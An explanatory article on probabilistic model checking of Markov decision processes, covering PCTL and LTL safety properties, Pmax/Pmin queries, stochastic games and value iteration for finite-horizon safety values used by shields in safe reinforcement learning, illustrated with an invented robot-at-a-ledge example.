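# Probabilistic model checking of safety in Markov decision processes: finite-horizon safety values and safe actions

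## What is a Markov decision process, and what does it mean to check one?

Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely a system is to meet a requirement when part of its behaviour is random. An engineer writes a mathematical model of the system and states the requirement in a formal language. A program called a model checker then analyses the whole model and returns a verdict or a probability. Computer scientists first built such methods for randomised algorithms and network protocols. In recent years they have increasingly applied them to agents that have to act under uncertainty, such as robots, drones and programs that learn by trial and error. The usual model for such an agent is the Markov decision process (MDP), and much of the work concerns safety. Given where the agent is and what it might do next, what is the highest probability with which it can avoid disaster for the next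 h steps?

### States, actions and paths

An MDP has a finite set of states, including an initial state, and a finite set of actions, some of which may not be available in every state. For each state s and each action a available in s, the model gives a probability distribution over next states, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that the next state is s′. Kwiatkowska and Parker's definition in *Automated Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* also attaches labels to states, such as "hazard" or "goal", so that a requirement can refer to them. At each discrete time step, the agent chooses an available action, and the next state is drawn from the corresponding distribution.

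A small robot has to reach a docking station on the far side of a ledge. It can be away from the ledge (A), at the ledge (L), docked (D) or crashed (X).

| State | Action | Next state, with probability |
|---|---|---|
| A (away) | wait | A 0.5, L 0.5 |
| A (away) | approach | L 1 |
| L (ledge) | back | A 0.95, X 0.05 |
| L (ledge) | cross | D 0.9, X 0.1 |
| D (docked) | stay | D 1 |
| X (crashed) | stay | X 1 |

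A robot that waits drifts to the ledge half the time. At the ledge, backing off is the less dangerous of the two moves, but the robot still has to cross afterwards. Once it has crossed, it is permanently out of danger. D and X each have a single action that leads back to the same state, which is the usual way to model an ending. X is the only unsafe state. The numbers are invented, and the model is small enough to check by hand.

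"Markov" means that the distribution over next states depends only on the current state and action. The state must therefore include any part of the past that matters, and deciding what matters is most of the work of modelling. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the model checker Storm, uses the example of Orchard, a children's board game in which players throw a die to gather fruit before a raven arrives. The state records the fruit left on each tree, the raven's distance and the last throw. It omits the number of players, because they all play on the same side, and the contents of the basket, because these can be worked out from the fruit left on the trees.

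A path is an alternating sequence of states and actions in which every step has positive probability. In one path of the ledge example, the robot starts in A, waits and stays in A, waits again and drifts to L, then crosses to D. We cannot calculate the probability of this path from the table alone, because the table does not specify how the robot picks its actions.

### Fixing a policy

A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a distribution over actions, based on the history so far. The literature also calls it a strategy, a scheduler or an adversary. The simplest policies are memoryless and deterministic, meaning they assign one action to each state, for instance "approach in A, cross in L".

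Fixing a policy removes the choice of actions and turns the MDP into a Markov chain, a model in which each state has exactly one distribution over next states. Under "approach in A, cross in L", the chain goes from A to L with probability 1, then from L to D with probability 0.9 or to X with probability 0.1. A robot that starts in A therefore crashes with probability 0.1, and can crash only on the second step. Under "wait in A, cross in L", the path A, A, L, D has probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.225. Two paths lead to a crash within three steps. The robot either drifts to the ledge on the first step and then slips (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05), or drifts there on the second step and then slips (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025), so the probability of a crash within three steps is 0.075.

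Policies with memory need a larger chain. Suppose the robot always approaches, backs off on its first visit to the ledge and crosses on its second. A chain with four states cannot represent this behaviour because the state L no longer determines the action. In the general case, Kwiatkowska and Parker use whole histories, the finite paths of the MDP, as the states of the chain, which makes it infinite. Here one extra copy of A and of L is enough. The robot crashes on the first visit with probability 0.05, and otherwise crosses later and crashes with probability 0.1. The total crash probability is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145, which is worse than the 0.1 for crossing on the first visit.

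### Chance and choice

An MDP thus contains two kinds of uncertainty, chance and choice. The table gives probabilities for chance events, such as the one-in-ten chance that the robot slips when it crosses, but not for the robot's decision to cross. Instead of assuming a probability for that decision, we analyze what happens under the best policy or the worst.

Over two steps from A, the only decisions that matter are the robot's first action and its second action if the first has brought it to L. Waiting and then backing off gives a crash probability of 0.025. Waiting and then crossing gives 0.05, as does approaching and then backing off. Approaching and then crossing gives 0.1. Choosing randomly among these policies gives a weighted average of their crash probabilities, so every policy has a crash probability between 0.025 and 0.1.

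Suppose the probability of a crash within two steps must be at most 0.06. In the ledge example, three of the four policies meet this requirement, but the worst policy crashes with probability 0.1. Kwiatkowska and Parker use "verification" for the problem of whether every policy meets a requirement, and "strategy synthesis" for the problem of whether some policy does. They point out that essentially the same computation solves both. The checker finds the largest or smallest probability over all policies and compares it with the bound.

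Which of the two questions is appropriate depends on who makes the choices. In a network protocol, the open choices may be the order in which parallel components act. No one controls that order, so the designer wants the worst case. In a security model, the choices can belong to an attacker, and the "best" policy is then an attack. Kwiatkowska and Parker mention work that generated PIN-guessing attacks on hardware security modules in this way. For a robot deciding its own moves, the best case is the natural one to compute. (Where an agent and an opponent both choose, the model becomes a stochastic game.) The safety value of an action is also a best case. It is the highest probability of staying safe for h steps if the agent takes that action now and the safest available actions afterwards, which an agent with another goal, such as making a delivery, may not do.

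### What a model checker covers

Model checking began as a method for checking qualitative properties, which either hold or fail, and was later extended to quantities such as probabilities (Baier, de Alfaro and colleagues, 2018, *Model Checking Probabilistic Systems*). In the original form, the checker receives a finite model and a requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. If the model doesn't meet the requirement, the checker can produce a counterexample, a run that violates it.

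A model checker accounts for every possible run, not just those that somebody thought to test. Lecture slides on the website of PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's point that testing can reveal errors but can never show that none are left.

Simulation falls in between. Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues (2024), in *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification*, divide most tools into those that run a numerical algorithm over a complete representation of the state space and those that sample random runs and analyse the sample statistically. A thousand simulated runs of "approach in A, cross in L" would produce about 100 crashes, give or take ten or so, which gives a decent estimate of the crash probability, 0.1. But simulation requires choosing a policy first, and a thousand runs of one policy reveal very little about the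 others. Rare events are also hard to estimate by simulation. One of Kwiatkowska and Parker's sample requirements is that the probability of an airbag failing to deploy in time be at most 10⁻⁶, and at that rate a million simulated crashes would show one failure on average. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, find sampling particularly suited to models without choice and to questions about a limited period of time, a combination common in biology.

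The checker covers every behaviour of the model, but the model may not match the real system. If the real robot slips on three crossings in ten, a checker working from the table above will still report one in ten, which is correct for the model. If a second robot sometimes blocks the ledge and the model has no state for that, the checker will not find the collision. A checker of this kind also settles only one finite model at a time. Kwiatkowska and colleagues' survey gives an example. In 2005 McIver and Morgan studied an algorithm by which a network of machines recovers from a faulty configuration, and conjectured which starting configurations make the recovery slowest. Probabilistic model checking supported the conjecture but could not prove it for networks of every size, and a proof took more than ten years longer.

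A probabilistic check can return a yes or a no, but asking for a number is usually more informative. For many queries, the tool computes that number for every state, not just the initial one. Volk and colleagues show this on a reduced Orchard game with 90 states, where the players win with probability 0.571 under the best policy. In one later state, their winning probability is 0.671, and it falls to 0.361 if the raven then takes a step. At a point where the players may choose which fruit to pick, one choice leads to a state with a winning probability of 19/24 and the other to a state with 20/27, so the first choice is better. For the ledge example and a horizon of two steps, the highest probabilities of staying safe are 0.975 in A, 0.95 in L, 1 in D and 0 in X.

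### From randomised algorithms to learning agents

The first algorithms date from the 1980s. According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, these were mainly meant to prove randomised algorithms correct, which had been hard to do by hand when several processes ran at once. Temporal logics with probability built in followed in the 1990s. The most widely used, PCTL, was published in 1994 for Markov chains and in 1995 for MDPs. Engineers could use it to state reliability and performance requirements for computer networks, with explicit bounds on probability. A counterpart for continuous-time systems appeared later in the decade.

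Software tools made this theory usable by people outside the field. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker released the fourth major version of PRISM in 2011, and they drew from the tool's bibliography some 400 publications on applications, from Bluetooth to pacemakers. Storm is newer, and *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm (Extended Abstract)* (2016) is an early description of it. Its developers have worked on making it fast and, more recently, on letting other programs call it from Python. By 2019 there were enough such tools to compare nine of them on 100 benchmark problems. Early users mostly wanted to know whether a finished design met its specification, while many recent users want the checker to produce the policy. This change has brought the field close to planning and reinforcement learning, which also often use MDPs.

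Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a policy from experience. The agent acts, the environment returns a new observation and a reward, and over many episodes the agent adjusts its policy to collect more reward. It can learn without knowing the transition probabilities in advance, but it then has to explore, trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict, as well as exploit what it has found to work. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) traces the safety problem first to exploration, since an agent that is uncertain about its environment will sometimes choose harmful actions. Penalties can make unsafe actions rarer, but the paper stresses that even an agent that has stopped exploring and does what it rates best is not guaranteed to be safe.

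In the ledge example, a learner that picks at random between "back" and "cross" crashes on 7.5 per cent of its visits to L. To learn from experience that crossing is twice as dangerous as backing off, it might try each action a thousand times, crashing about 150 times in total. Those crashes are harmless in a simulator but could wreck a physical robot.

A single verdict on a finished policy is of little help to such an agent, because its policy keeps changing while it learns. Before it acts, it needs a number for each available action. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, saw that model checking can provide these numbers. The algorithms compute a probability for every possible decision in the MDP, which the agent's software can look up at run time. This requires a model of whatever affects safety, which ordinary reinforcement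 learning does not need.

The method starts with an MDP that keeps only the features relevant to safety, and a requirement written in temporal logic. A model checker uses both to compute how safe each action can be in each state. A threshold then determines which actions are safe enough, and a component called a shield restricts the agent to those actions during learning, and afterwards if the operator leaves it on. TEMPEST, a tool built on Storm, computes such shields from a model and a requirement.

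## How is a safety requirement written as a temporal property?

To make "don't crash" precise, we must specify which states count as a crash and how long the robot must avoid them. Labels identify the crash states. In the ledge example, state A is labelled "away", L "ledge", D "docked" and X "unsafe". Temporal operators specify how long the robot must avoid the crash states, by turning statements about single states into statements that a whole path either satisfies or violates.

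### The operators, read along one path

For example, a robot might wait twice, drift to the ledge on its second step, then cross and stay docked. Its states are A, A, L, D, D and so on, numbered from 0. The notation below follows *The P operator*, a page of the PRISM manual, where an exclamation mark means "not". The operator "next" is written X, which is also the name of the crashed state, so formulas will refer to that state only by its label.

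| Formula | Reading | On the path A, A, L, D, D, … |
|---|---|---|
| `X "away"` | the next state is "away" | true, state 1 is A |
| `"away" U "ledge"` | "ledge" comes at some point, and every state before it is "away" | true, at state 2 |
| `"away" U<=1 "ledge"` | the same, within one step | false, L comes one step too late |
| `F "docked"` | eventually "docked" | true, at state 3 |
| `F<=2 "docked"` | "docked" within two steps | false |
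| `G !"unsafe"` | always not "unsafe" | true |
| `G<=2 "away"` | "away" now and for two steps | false, state 2 is L |

`F a` is shorthand for `true U a`, and `G a` is shorthand for saying that "not a" never happens. The "weak until" `a W b` is like `a U b` but does not require b ever to become true, so it also holds on a path where a holds forever.

The bound counts transitions from the current state, so `G<=2` covers three states. A robot that has already crashed fails `G<=h !"unsafe"` for every h, even h = 0. PRISM also accepts `F<3`, which is the same as `F<=2`, and `F=10`, which applies only to step 10. In the ledge example, `F=10 "unsafe"` and `F<=10 "unsafe"` are equivalent because a crashed robot stays crashed. In a model where somebody puts a crashed robot back, a run with a crash at step 6 could satisfy `F<=10 "unsafe"` but not `F=10 "unsafe"`.

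### Safety and liveness

A robot's run violates "never crash" at the moment the robot crashes, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo the violation. A run that violates "eventually dock" has no such moment, because after any number of steps the robot might still dock later.

Formally, a requirement is a safety property if every run that violates it starts with a bad prefix, a finite sequence whose every continuation violates the requirement. Kupferman and Vardi use this to simplify model checking, because a program can look for violations of a safety property by checking finite sequences, which is easier than checking infinite ones.

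The other kind of requirement is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider (1985) proposed a formal definition in *Defining liveness*, meant to capture the idea that something good eventually happens. As Tripakis (2019) states it in *Safety and Liveness*, a property is a liveness property if every finite run has some continuation that satisfies it. The definition covers all conceivable sequences, including those the model cannot produce. "Eventually dock" is therefore a liveness property in the ledge example, even though a crashed robot can never dock. The path A, L, X is not a bad prefix for it, because docking after the crash is ruled out only by the transition table, not by the requirement itself.

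Alpern and Schneider also showed that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, `!"unsafe" U "docked"` requires the robot to dock without crashing first. Its safety part is `!"unsafe" W "docked"` and its liveness part is `F "docked"`. A robot that shuttles between A and L forever without slipping satisfies the safety part but not the liveness part. Safety values concern only the safety part, so whatever else picks the robot's actions has to get it to dock.

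A deadline turns "eventually dock" into a safety property. If the robot has not docked by state 3, it has violated `F<=3 "docked"`, and the first four states of its run are a bad prefix. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues list "termination occurs within at most k steps" as an example of a safety property in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*. Writing out the bound also shows this. `F<=2 "docked"` means that the robot is docked now, in the next state, or in the one after that. Kwiatkowska and Parker point out that, because bounded operators can be written out this way, they add no expressive power.

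Adding a bound of h steps to `G !"unsafe"` also lets a run of h steps confirm or refute the requirement, whereas a finite run can only refute the unbounded version. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses a bounded requirement of this form, that an agent must not reach an unsafe position within 30 steps.

### From paths to probabilities

Many paths can start in one state, some of them safe and some not. PCTL, the logic from the 1990s mentioned above, deals with this through an operator P that bounds the probability of a path formula. Its grammar, as Forejt and colleagues give it for MDPs, has two levels:

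```
state formula   φ ::= true | label | φ & φ | !φ | P~p [ ψ ]
path formula    ψ ::= X φ | φ U<=k φ | φ U φ
```

Here ~ stands for one of <, <=, >= and >, and p for a number between 0 and 1. A state satisfies `P>=p [ ψ ]` if, under every policy, the probability that a path from that state satisfies ψ is at least p. Checking a lower bound therefore means computing the smallest probability over all policies, and checking an upper bound means computing the largest.

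A formula with a probability bound is true in a state only if the bound holds under every policy. In state A, `P>=0.95 [ G<=2 !"unsafe" ]` is false because a robot that approaches and then crosses stays safe with probability only 0.9. But `P<0.95 [ G<=2 !"unsafe" ]` is also false, because a robot that waits and then backs off if necessary stays safe with probability 0.975. Reversing the inequality therefore does not negate the formula. The aim in strategy synthesis is instead to find out whether some policy stays safe with probability at least 0.95. Forejt and colleagues show how to express this question in PCTL, here as `!P<0.95 [ G<=2 !"unsafe" ]`, which means that not every policy has a safety probability below 0.95 and is true in A.

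PCTL allows only one temporal operator inside each P, so combining operators requires nesting one P formula inside another, as in `P>=1 [ F P>0.99 [ G<=100 "oper" ] ]`. This formula requires that the system almost surely reach a state from which it stays operational for 100 steps with probability above 0.99. Each P quantifies over all policies separately, so the inner probability bound must hold under every policy the system could follow from that state, including policies different from the one it followed to get there.

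The PRISM query `Pmax=? [ G<=h !"unsafe" ]` computes the highest probability, over all policies, of avoiding unsafe states for h steps. In a given state, this probability equals the safety value of the best available action.

### Pmax and Pmin

A safety requirement can be written as the probability of staying safe or the probability of a violation. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) defines an action's safety value through the maximal probability of avoiding the unsafe states. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a Python interface to TEMPEST with the example query `Pmin=? [ F<=15 "unsafe" ]`, which computes the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps. Rieder and colleagues also define risk as a minimum.

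The two conventions carry the same information. Every path either avoids the unsafe states or reaches one of them, so under any fixed policy σ the two probabilities add up to 1. Taking the maximum over policies gives

Pmax(G !unsafe) = max over σ of [1 − Prσ(F unsafe)] = 1 − min over σ of Prσ(F unsafe) = 1 − Pmin(F unsafe).

The same holds with a bound of h on both sides. For instance, from A with h = 2, the lowest probability of crashing is 0.025, so the highest probability of staying safe is 1 − 0.025 = 0.975.

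When a safety property is rewritten using F instead of G, the maximum probability must become a minimum. A common mistake is to write `Pmax=? [ F<=h "unsafe" ]`, perhaps because "max" sounds like maximum safety. This returns the crash probability under the most dangerous policy. The mistake does more than make the numbers pessimistic. For example, if the robot at the ledge has a horizon of three steps and backs off, it has two steps left in A, where its crash probability is 0.025 under the best policy and 0.1 under the worst.

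| Action at L, h = 3 | Crash probability if the safest actions follow | Crash probability if the most dangerous actions follow |
|---|---|---|
| back | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.025 = 0.07375 | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145 |
| cross | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Under the wrong query, crossing appears safer than backing off, which reverses the correct order. With a risk limit of 0.1, a shield built on the last column would block the robot from backing off.

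When nobody controls the order of events in a protocol, `Pmin=? [ F<=h "unsafe" ]` is too optimistic because it gives the failure probability under the most favorable order. Computing the worst case requires `Pmax`.

### Requirements that depend on history

We can tell from the robot's current state whether it has crashed, but other requirements depend on the past. Suppose the motor overheats, so the robot must stop between one crossing and the next. In the original ledge example the robot never crosses twice, so we add an action for the docked robot, "return", which takes it from D back to L by a safe detour with probability 1. Choosing "stay" in D counts as a stop. The state L alone then doesn't determine whether the robot may cross, because it doesn't record whether the robot has stopped since its last crossing.

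Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express this requirement, which doesn't fit into a single PCTL operator. In LTL, one path formula can combine temporal operators freely: `G ("cross" => X (!"cross" W "stop"))`. This formula means that after every crossing, there is no further crossing until a stop. PRISM accepts LTL formulas inside P, but its labels describe states, so a modeller has to record the last action in a variable to refer to it there.

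Only some LTL formulas express safety properties. A formula certainly does if its only temporal operators are "next", "always" and "weak until" and it applies "not" only to labels. The formula above can be rewritten in that form. Tappler and colleagues take the requirements for their shields from this safety fragment of LTL. Manolios and Trefler credit Sistla with characterising safety and liveness for temporal-logic formulas in general.

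To compute probabilities for such a requirement, we add the missing memory to the model. The memory takes the form of an error automaton, a small machine that reads the run action by action and ends up in a special state once it has read a bad prefix. Here it needs three states and starts in "ready":

| Memory | after "cross" | after "stay" | after any other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| ready | crossed | ready | ready |
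| crossed | violated | ready | crossed |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

The product of the MDP and the automaton is a new MDP whose 4 × 3 = 12 states are pairs such as (L, crossed). When the robot acts, the first component changes according to the transition probabilities and the second according to the automaton. For example, from (L, crossed), the action "cross" leads to (D, violated) with probability 0.9 and to (X, violated) with probability 0.1. We then mark every pair whose second component is "violated" and every pair in which the robot has crashed. The whole requirement is now `G<=h !"marked"`, which the checker can treat just like "never crash".

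The construction works because the automaton is deterministic, with exactly one next memory for each action. Each path of the product therefore matches a single path of the original model and has the same probability. Forejt and colleagues use this to show that the minimum probability of meeting a safety property is one minus the maximum probability of reaching a marked state in the product. Exchanging minimum and maximum gives the version used for safety values. In their example, a machine should warn before it shuts down. When it detects a fault, it warns first with probability 0.8 and shuts down immediately with probability 0.2. The probability of reaching the marked state in the product is 0.2, so the requirement holds with probability 0.8.

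In the ledge product, the one-step safety value of crossing is 0.9 at (L, ready) and 0 at (L, crossed), although the robot is in the same place in both states. Longer horizons reveal a problem that is hard to see in the English requirement. The robot can stop only on the far side, so if it returns without having stayed in D, it can never legally cross again. It has to keep backing off, with a 5 per cent chance of a crash each time, and its safety value falls towards zero as the horizon grows. At (L, ready) the value never falls below 0.9, because the robot can cross and then stay docked.

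A shield computed on the product also needs this memory at run time. It looks up pairs of a model state and an automaton state, so the robot's software must update "ready" and "crossed" as the robot moves. Modellers often skip the automaton and add a variable to the model by hand for the same purpose, which amounts to building the product themselves.

Kupferman and Vardi call an automaton "tight" if it recognises all the bad prefixes of a property. A tight automaton generated from a formula can have a size doubly exponential in the formula's length. *Model checking of safety properties* (2001) avoids this blow-up by searching for bad prefixes with the same automaton that serves for general properties. However, an automaton that recognises some violations a few steps late is good enough for checking that a violation never occurs, but with a finite horizon of h steps it will miss violations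 near the end.

### Who has to keep the system safe?

In a stochastic game, several players choose actions, and a query has to specify which of them are trying to keep the system safe. Suppose the wind is a second player in the crossing example. When the robot chooses "cross", the model now moves to a new state E (exposed), where the wind picks "calm" or "gust". Calm keeps the probabilities at 0.9 for docking and 0.1 for a crash. A gust changes them to 0.7 and 0.3.

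The logic rPATL extends PCTL with the names of a coalition in double angle brackets. `<<robot>> P>=p [ ψ ]` is true if the robot has a strategy that makes ψ hold with probability at least p whatever the other players do. In E, the query `<<robot>> Pmax=? [ G<=1 !"unsafe" ]` returns 0.7, because the wind's choices are assumed to minimize the probability of staying safe. With `<<robot,wind>>` it returns 0.9, because the wind's choices are then assumed to maximize it. When Pranger and Könighofer build a shield for a game, the coalition consists of the players whose actions the shield guards, and all others count as adversaries. Including the wind by mistake would give a shield that relies on favorable wind.

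The coalition also resolves the ambiguity between "some policy" and "every policy". In the original ledge example the robot is the only player, so `<<robot>> P>=0.95 [ G<=2 !"unsafe" ]` is true if some policy reaches 0.95, which is the case in A. With an empty coalition, `<<>>`, no player is trying to keep the system safe, so the formula is true only if every policy reaches 0.95, which is not the case. The identity between Pmax and Pmin also holds in games if the coalition is the same on both sides.

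### Mistakes that a checker accepts

A checker rejects a formula it cannot parse, but it will happily evaluate one that means something other than its author intended.

Step counts are a frequent source of such errors, especially in games. In the windy version of the ledge, crossing takes two model steps, one for the robot and one for the wind. With h = 1 at L, crossing has a safety value of 1, because the wind has not moved yet, while backing off has 0.95. With h = 2, crossing drops to 0.7 and backing off stays at 0.95. A horizon one step too short therefore gives the worst action the highest safety value. *PRISM-games* (Kwiatkowska, Parker and Wiltsche, 2017) describes a model in which three robots take turns moving around a grid, so a full round takes three steps. One of its sample properties is that the first robot can reach its goal within 10 steps while avoiding hazards. If that robot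 moves first, it gets four moves in 10 steps, and a limit of ten rounds would have to be written as 30 steps.

A label that applies to no state is more dangerous, because the result looks excellent. In PRISM a label is a condition on the model's variables, such as "the robot is in cell 5". If someone renumbers the cells and forgets to update the label, `G<=h !"unsafe"` may hold with probability 1 everywhere, and the shield will allow every action. The "wrong" query from earlier, `Pmax=? [ F "unsafe" ]`, is a good test for this. If it returns 0, no policy can reach a state labelled "unsafe", and a broken label is a far more likely explanation than a system with no unsafe behaviour. An implication can also be trivially true, as when "after every crossing, stop" holds in a model where a typing error has made crossing impossible.

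Operator precedence can also change the meaning of a property. In PRISM, `F "ledge" & "docked"` means that the robot is eventually at the ledge and docked at the same time, which has probability 0 in the ledge example. `(F "ledge") & (F "docked")` means that both events eventually happen, possibly at different times. PRISM reports an error if those parentheses are omitted.

If a query specifies a coalition by number, PRISM counts the players from 1 in the order the model file lists them. If a new player is later inserted at the top of the list, `<<1>>` refers to that player, and the query computes how well the new player can keep the system safe.

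By default, PRISM prints the value for the initial state, or a range of values if there are several initial states. In the original ledge example, a robot that starts in D has a safety value of 1 for every horizon, so the printed value is correct but gives no information about the ledge.

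## How is the safety value of every state and action computed?

The query `Pmax=? [ G<=h !"unsafe" ]` yields one number per state, but an agent also needs a number for each action to choose between them. A model checker obtains both from the same calculation, working backward from the end of the horizon.

### The recursion

Let val(s, a, h) be the safety value of action a in state s, and best(s, h) the highest probability of staying safe for h steps from s. Tappler and colleagues write optval for the second quantity. With no steps left, only the current state matters. With more steps left, each value follows from the values for one step fewer:

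```
best(s, 0)   = 1 if s is safe, 0 if s is unsafe
val(s, a, h) = sum over s′ of  P(s, a, s′) × best(s′, h − 1)
best(s, h)   = max over a of val(s, a, h) if s is safe, 0 if s is unsafe
```

To see why the second line is correct, suppose the agent takes action a in a safe state s and then follows some policy. Its probability of staying safe for h steps is the average of its probabilities of staying safe for h − 1 steps from each next state s′, weighted by P(s, a, s′). No policy can make the probability from s′ higher than best(s′, h − 1). Because a policy can choose actions based on the state the agent reaches, a single policy can achieve this maximum for every s′. This argument relies on the Markov property. If the future also depended on how the agent got to s′, one number per state would not be enough.

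The third line takes a maximum over single actions because, as with whole policies, a random mixture can't do better than its best component. The same line sets the value of an unsafe state to 0. Without this rule, the sum would still give 0 for X in the ledge example, but in a model where somebody puts a crashed robot back, the sum would wrongly count the robot's safe steps after the crash.

The recursion also works for risks. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of an action as the weighted average of the lowest risks in the next states, with one fewer step to go. In the model of Jansen and colleagues, this average has only one term because the agent's own move always succeeds and the other agents then move at random in their own turns. The value of an action is therefore the value of the state it leads to.

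### The algorithm

A program can turn the three lines into a loop:

1. Make a list with one entry per state, 1 for each safe state and 0 for each unsafe one.
2. For every safe state and every action available in it, multiply the probability of each next state by that state's entry in the list, and add up the products.
3. Make a new list that holds the largest of these sums for each safe state and 0 for each unsafe one.
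4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, always reading from the newest complete list, until there have been h passes.
5. Output the sums from the last pass, which are the safety values for horizon h.

The new list must be separate from the old one. If the program overwrote the old entries as it went and updated L before A, its first pass over the ledge example would give A the value 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.975, which is the correct value for two steps, not one.

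Kwiatkowska and Parker describe this procedure as a fixed number of steps of value iteration, a standard method for solving MDPs. Because h fixes the number of steps in advance, the program doesn't need a test for when the values are accurate enough to stop, as it would for an unbounded horizon. The computation also produces the values for every shorter horizon.

### The ledge example for one to five steps

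In the ledge example, the risks are easier to follow than the safety values because most of the risks are small. The robot chooses between "wait" and "approach" in state A, and between "back" and "cross" in state L.

| Steps h | wait | approach | back | cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.0375 | 0.05 | 0.07375 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.055625 | 0.07375 | 0.085625 | 0.1 |
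| 5 | 0.070625 | 0.085625 | 0.10284 | 0.1 |

Each row needs only the row above it. To find the risk of waiting with four steps to go, we look up the lowest risks for three steps:

- In A the lowest risk for three steps is 0.0375, from "wait".
- In L it is 0.07375, from "back".
- Waiting leads to A or L with probability 0.5 each.
- The risk is 0.5 × 0.0375 + 0.5 × 0.07375 = 0.01875 + 0.036875 = 0.055625.

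This result then goes into the risk of backing off with five steps to go:

- Backing off leads to A with probability 0.95, with four steps left.
- In A the lowest risk for four steps is 0.055625, from "wait".
- Backing off leads to X with probability 0.05, where the risk is 1.
- The risk is 0.95 × 0.055625 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05284375 + 0.05 = 0.10284375.

Crossing has a risk of 0.1 in every row because only its first step is dangerous. The risk of approaching always equals the lowest risk at L in the row above, since approaching always leads to L. Backing off is safer than crossing with up to four steps to go. With five steps to go, crossing becomes slightly safer, because a robot that backs off has enough time to drift to the ledge again.

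### Cost, memory and very long horizons

Each pass uses every transition once, where a transition is a state, an action and a next state with positive probability. The number of multiplications is therefore at most h times the number of transitions. The ledge example has nine transitions, so five passes take at most 45 multiplications. A model with a million states, four actions per state and three possible outcomes per action has 12 million transitions. A horizon of 30 then takes at most 360 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds.

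The loop needs little memory because it stores only the old list and the new one. In the million-state model these take up about 16 megabytes, while the transitions take up around 150. The output adds one number per state and action, or 32 megabytes. Keeping these numbers for every number of remaining steps from 1 to 30 would take nearly a gigabyte, which matters to anyone who wants the optimal policy as well as the values. In practice, the memory needed for the transitions usually limits the size of the model, and models with too many states call for other methods.

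The running time is proportional to h, so it is exponential in the length of the input when h is written in binary. A horizon of a billion steps takes only 30 binary digits to write down, and each further digit doubles the number of passes. In 1987 Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that the problem is solvable in polynomial time if the horizon is at most polynomial in the size of the model, but they left the general case open. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) settled it by proving that, with the horizon written in binary, deciding whether a given action is an optimal first action is EXPTIME-complete. This problem is as hard as any solvable in exponential time, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for it. The proof encodes an arbitrary exponential-time computation in an MDP so that the best first action reveals whether the computation halts.

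The loop stores few numbers, but it can still need a lot of memory because those numbers can become exponentially long. In the ledge example, the probabilities in the table have at most two decimal places, but the exact risk of backing off already has eight after five passes. Model checkers normally avoid the problem by rounding to about 16 significant digits, which is accurate enough unless two actions are almost exactly tied.

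The theorem explicitly covers expected rewards and the highest probability of reaching a target, but not safety. The recursion for reaching a target differs from the one for safety only in its starting values, so there is little reason to expect safety to be easier. However, Balaji and colleagues note that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether some policy reaches a target within the horizon with probability 1. Whether some policy stays safe with probability 1 can also be decided in polynomial time, because the set of states where this is possible can only shrink as the horizon grows, and it stops shrinking after at most as many passes as there are states.

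The hardness result concerns horizons that are exponentially large compared with the model. Robots seldom have to plan that far ahead, so the result doesn't affect the horizons that people use for shields. A horizon of 30 takes 30 passes, whether it is written in decimal or binary.

### The best action depends on the steps left

A robot that starts in A with six steps to go should wait. If it drifts to the ledge on the first step, it has five steps left and should cross, but if it gets there one step later, it has four left and should back off. The optimal action at the ledge depends on the number of steps left, so no memoryless policy can achieve all the values in the table.

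When a requirement has a deadline, the policy has to depend on the time as well as the state. In an example from Kwiatkowska and Parker, a robot on a grid has to reach a goal within three steps. If it arrives in a certain cell after one step, it should go east, on a route that takes two moves and succeeds with probability 0.9. If it arrives after two steps, that route is too long, so it should try west instead.

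### What happens after the action

The risk of 0.10284 for backing off with five steps to go assumes that the robot then waits in A, and backs off again if it drifts to the ledge. The next table shows how much the risk changes if the robot does something else. In the middle column, the robot chooses between its two actions with equal probability whenever it is in A or L. In the last column, it always takes the most dangerous action, which we find by taking the highest risk instead of the lowest in every pass.

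| First action, h = 5 | Risk if the safest actions follow | Risk if coin tosses follow | Risk if the most dangerous actions follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait | 0.071 | 0.101 | 0.145 |
| approach | 0.086 | 0.108 | 0.145 |
| back | 0.103 | 0.139 | 0.188 |
| cross | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Crossing has the same risk in all three columns because the robot has no decisions left to make afterwards. For the other actions, the real risk is at least the value in the first column and at most the value in the last. An action is unsafe under every policy if the first value is unacceptable, and safe under every policy if the last value is acceptable. Otherwise, its safety depends on the robot's policy.

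Shields use the first column. The last column would be far too strict for most purposes because it assumes the agent is trying to crash. But the first can be too lenient. In the ledge example, waiting looks like the safest of the four actions in the first column, but it is slightly riskier than crossing if the robot chooses its later actions by coin toss.

### Choosing where to test a trained policy

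Once the policy is fixed after training, we can narrow the gap between the two limits by checking which actions it chooses. Querying the policy in every state may take a lot of computation, so *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that queries the most important states first. The method uses TEMPEST to compute two estimates for each state: an optimistic one, which is the probability of staying safe under the best policy, and a pessimistic one, which is the same probability under the worst policy.

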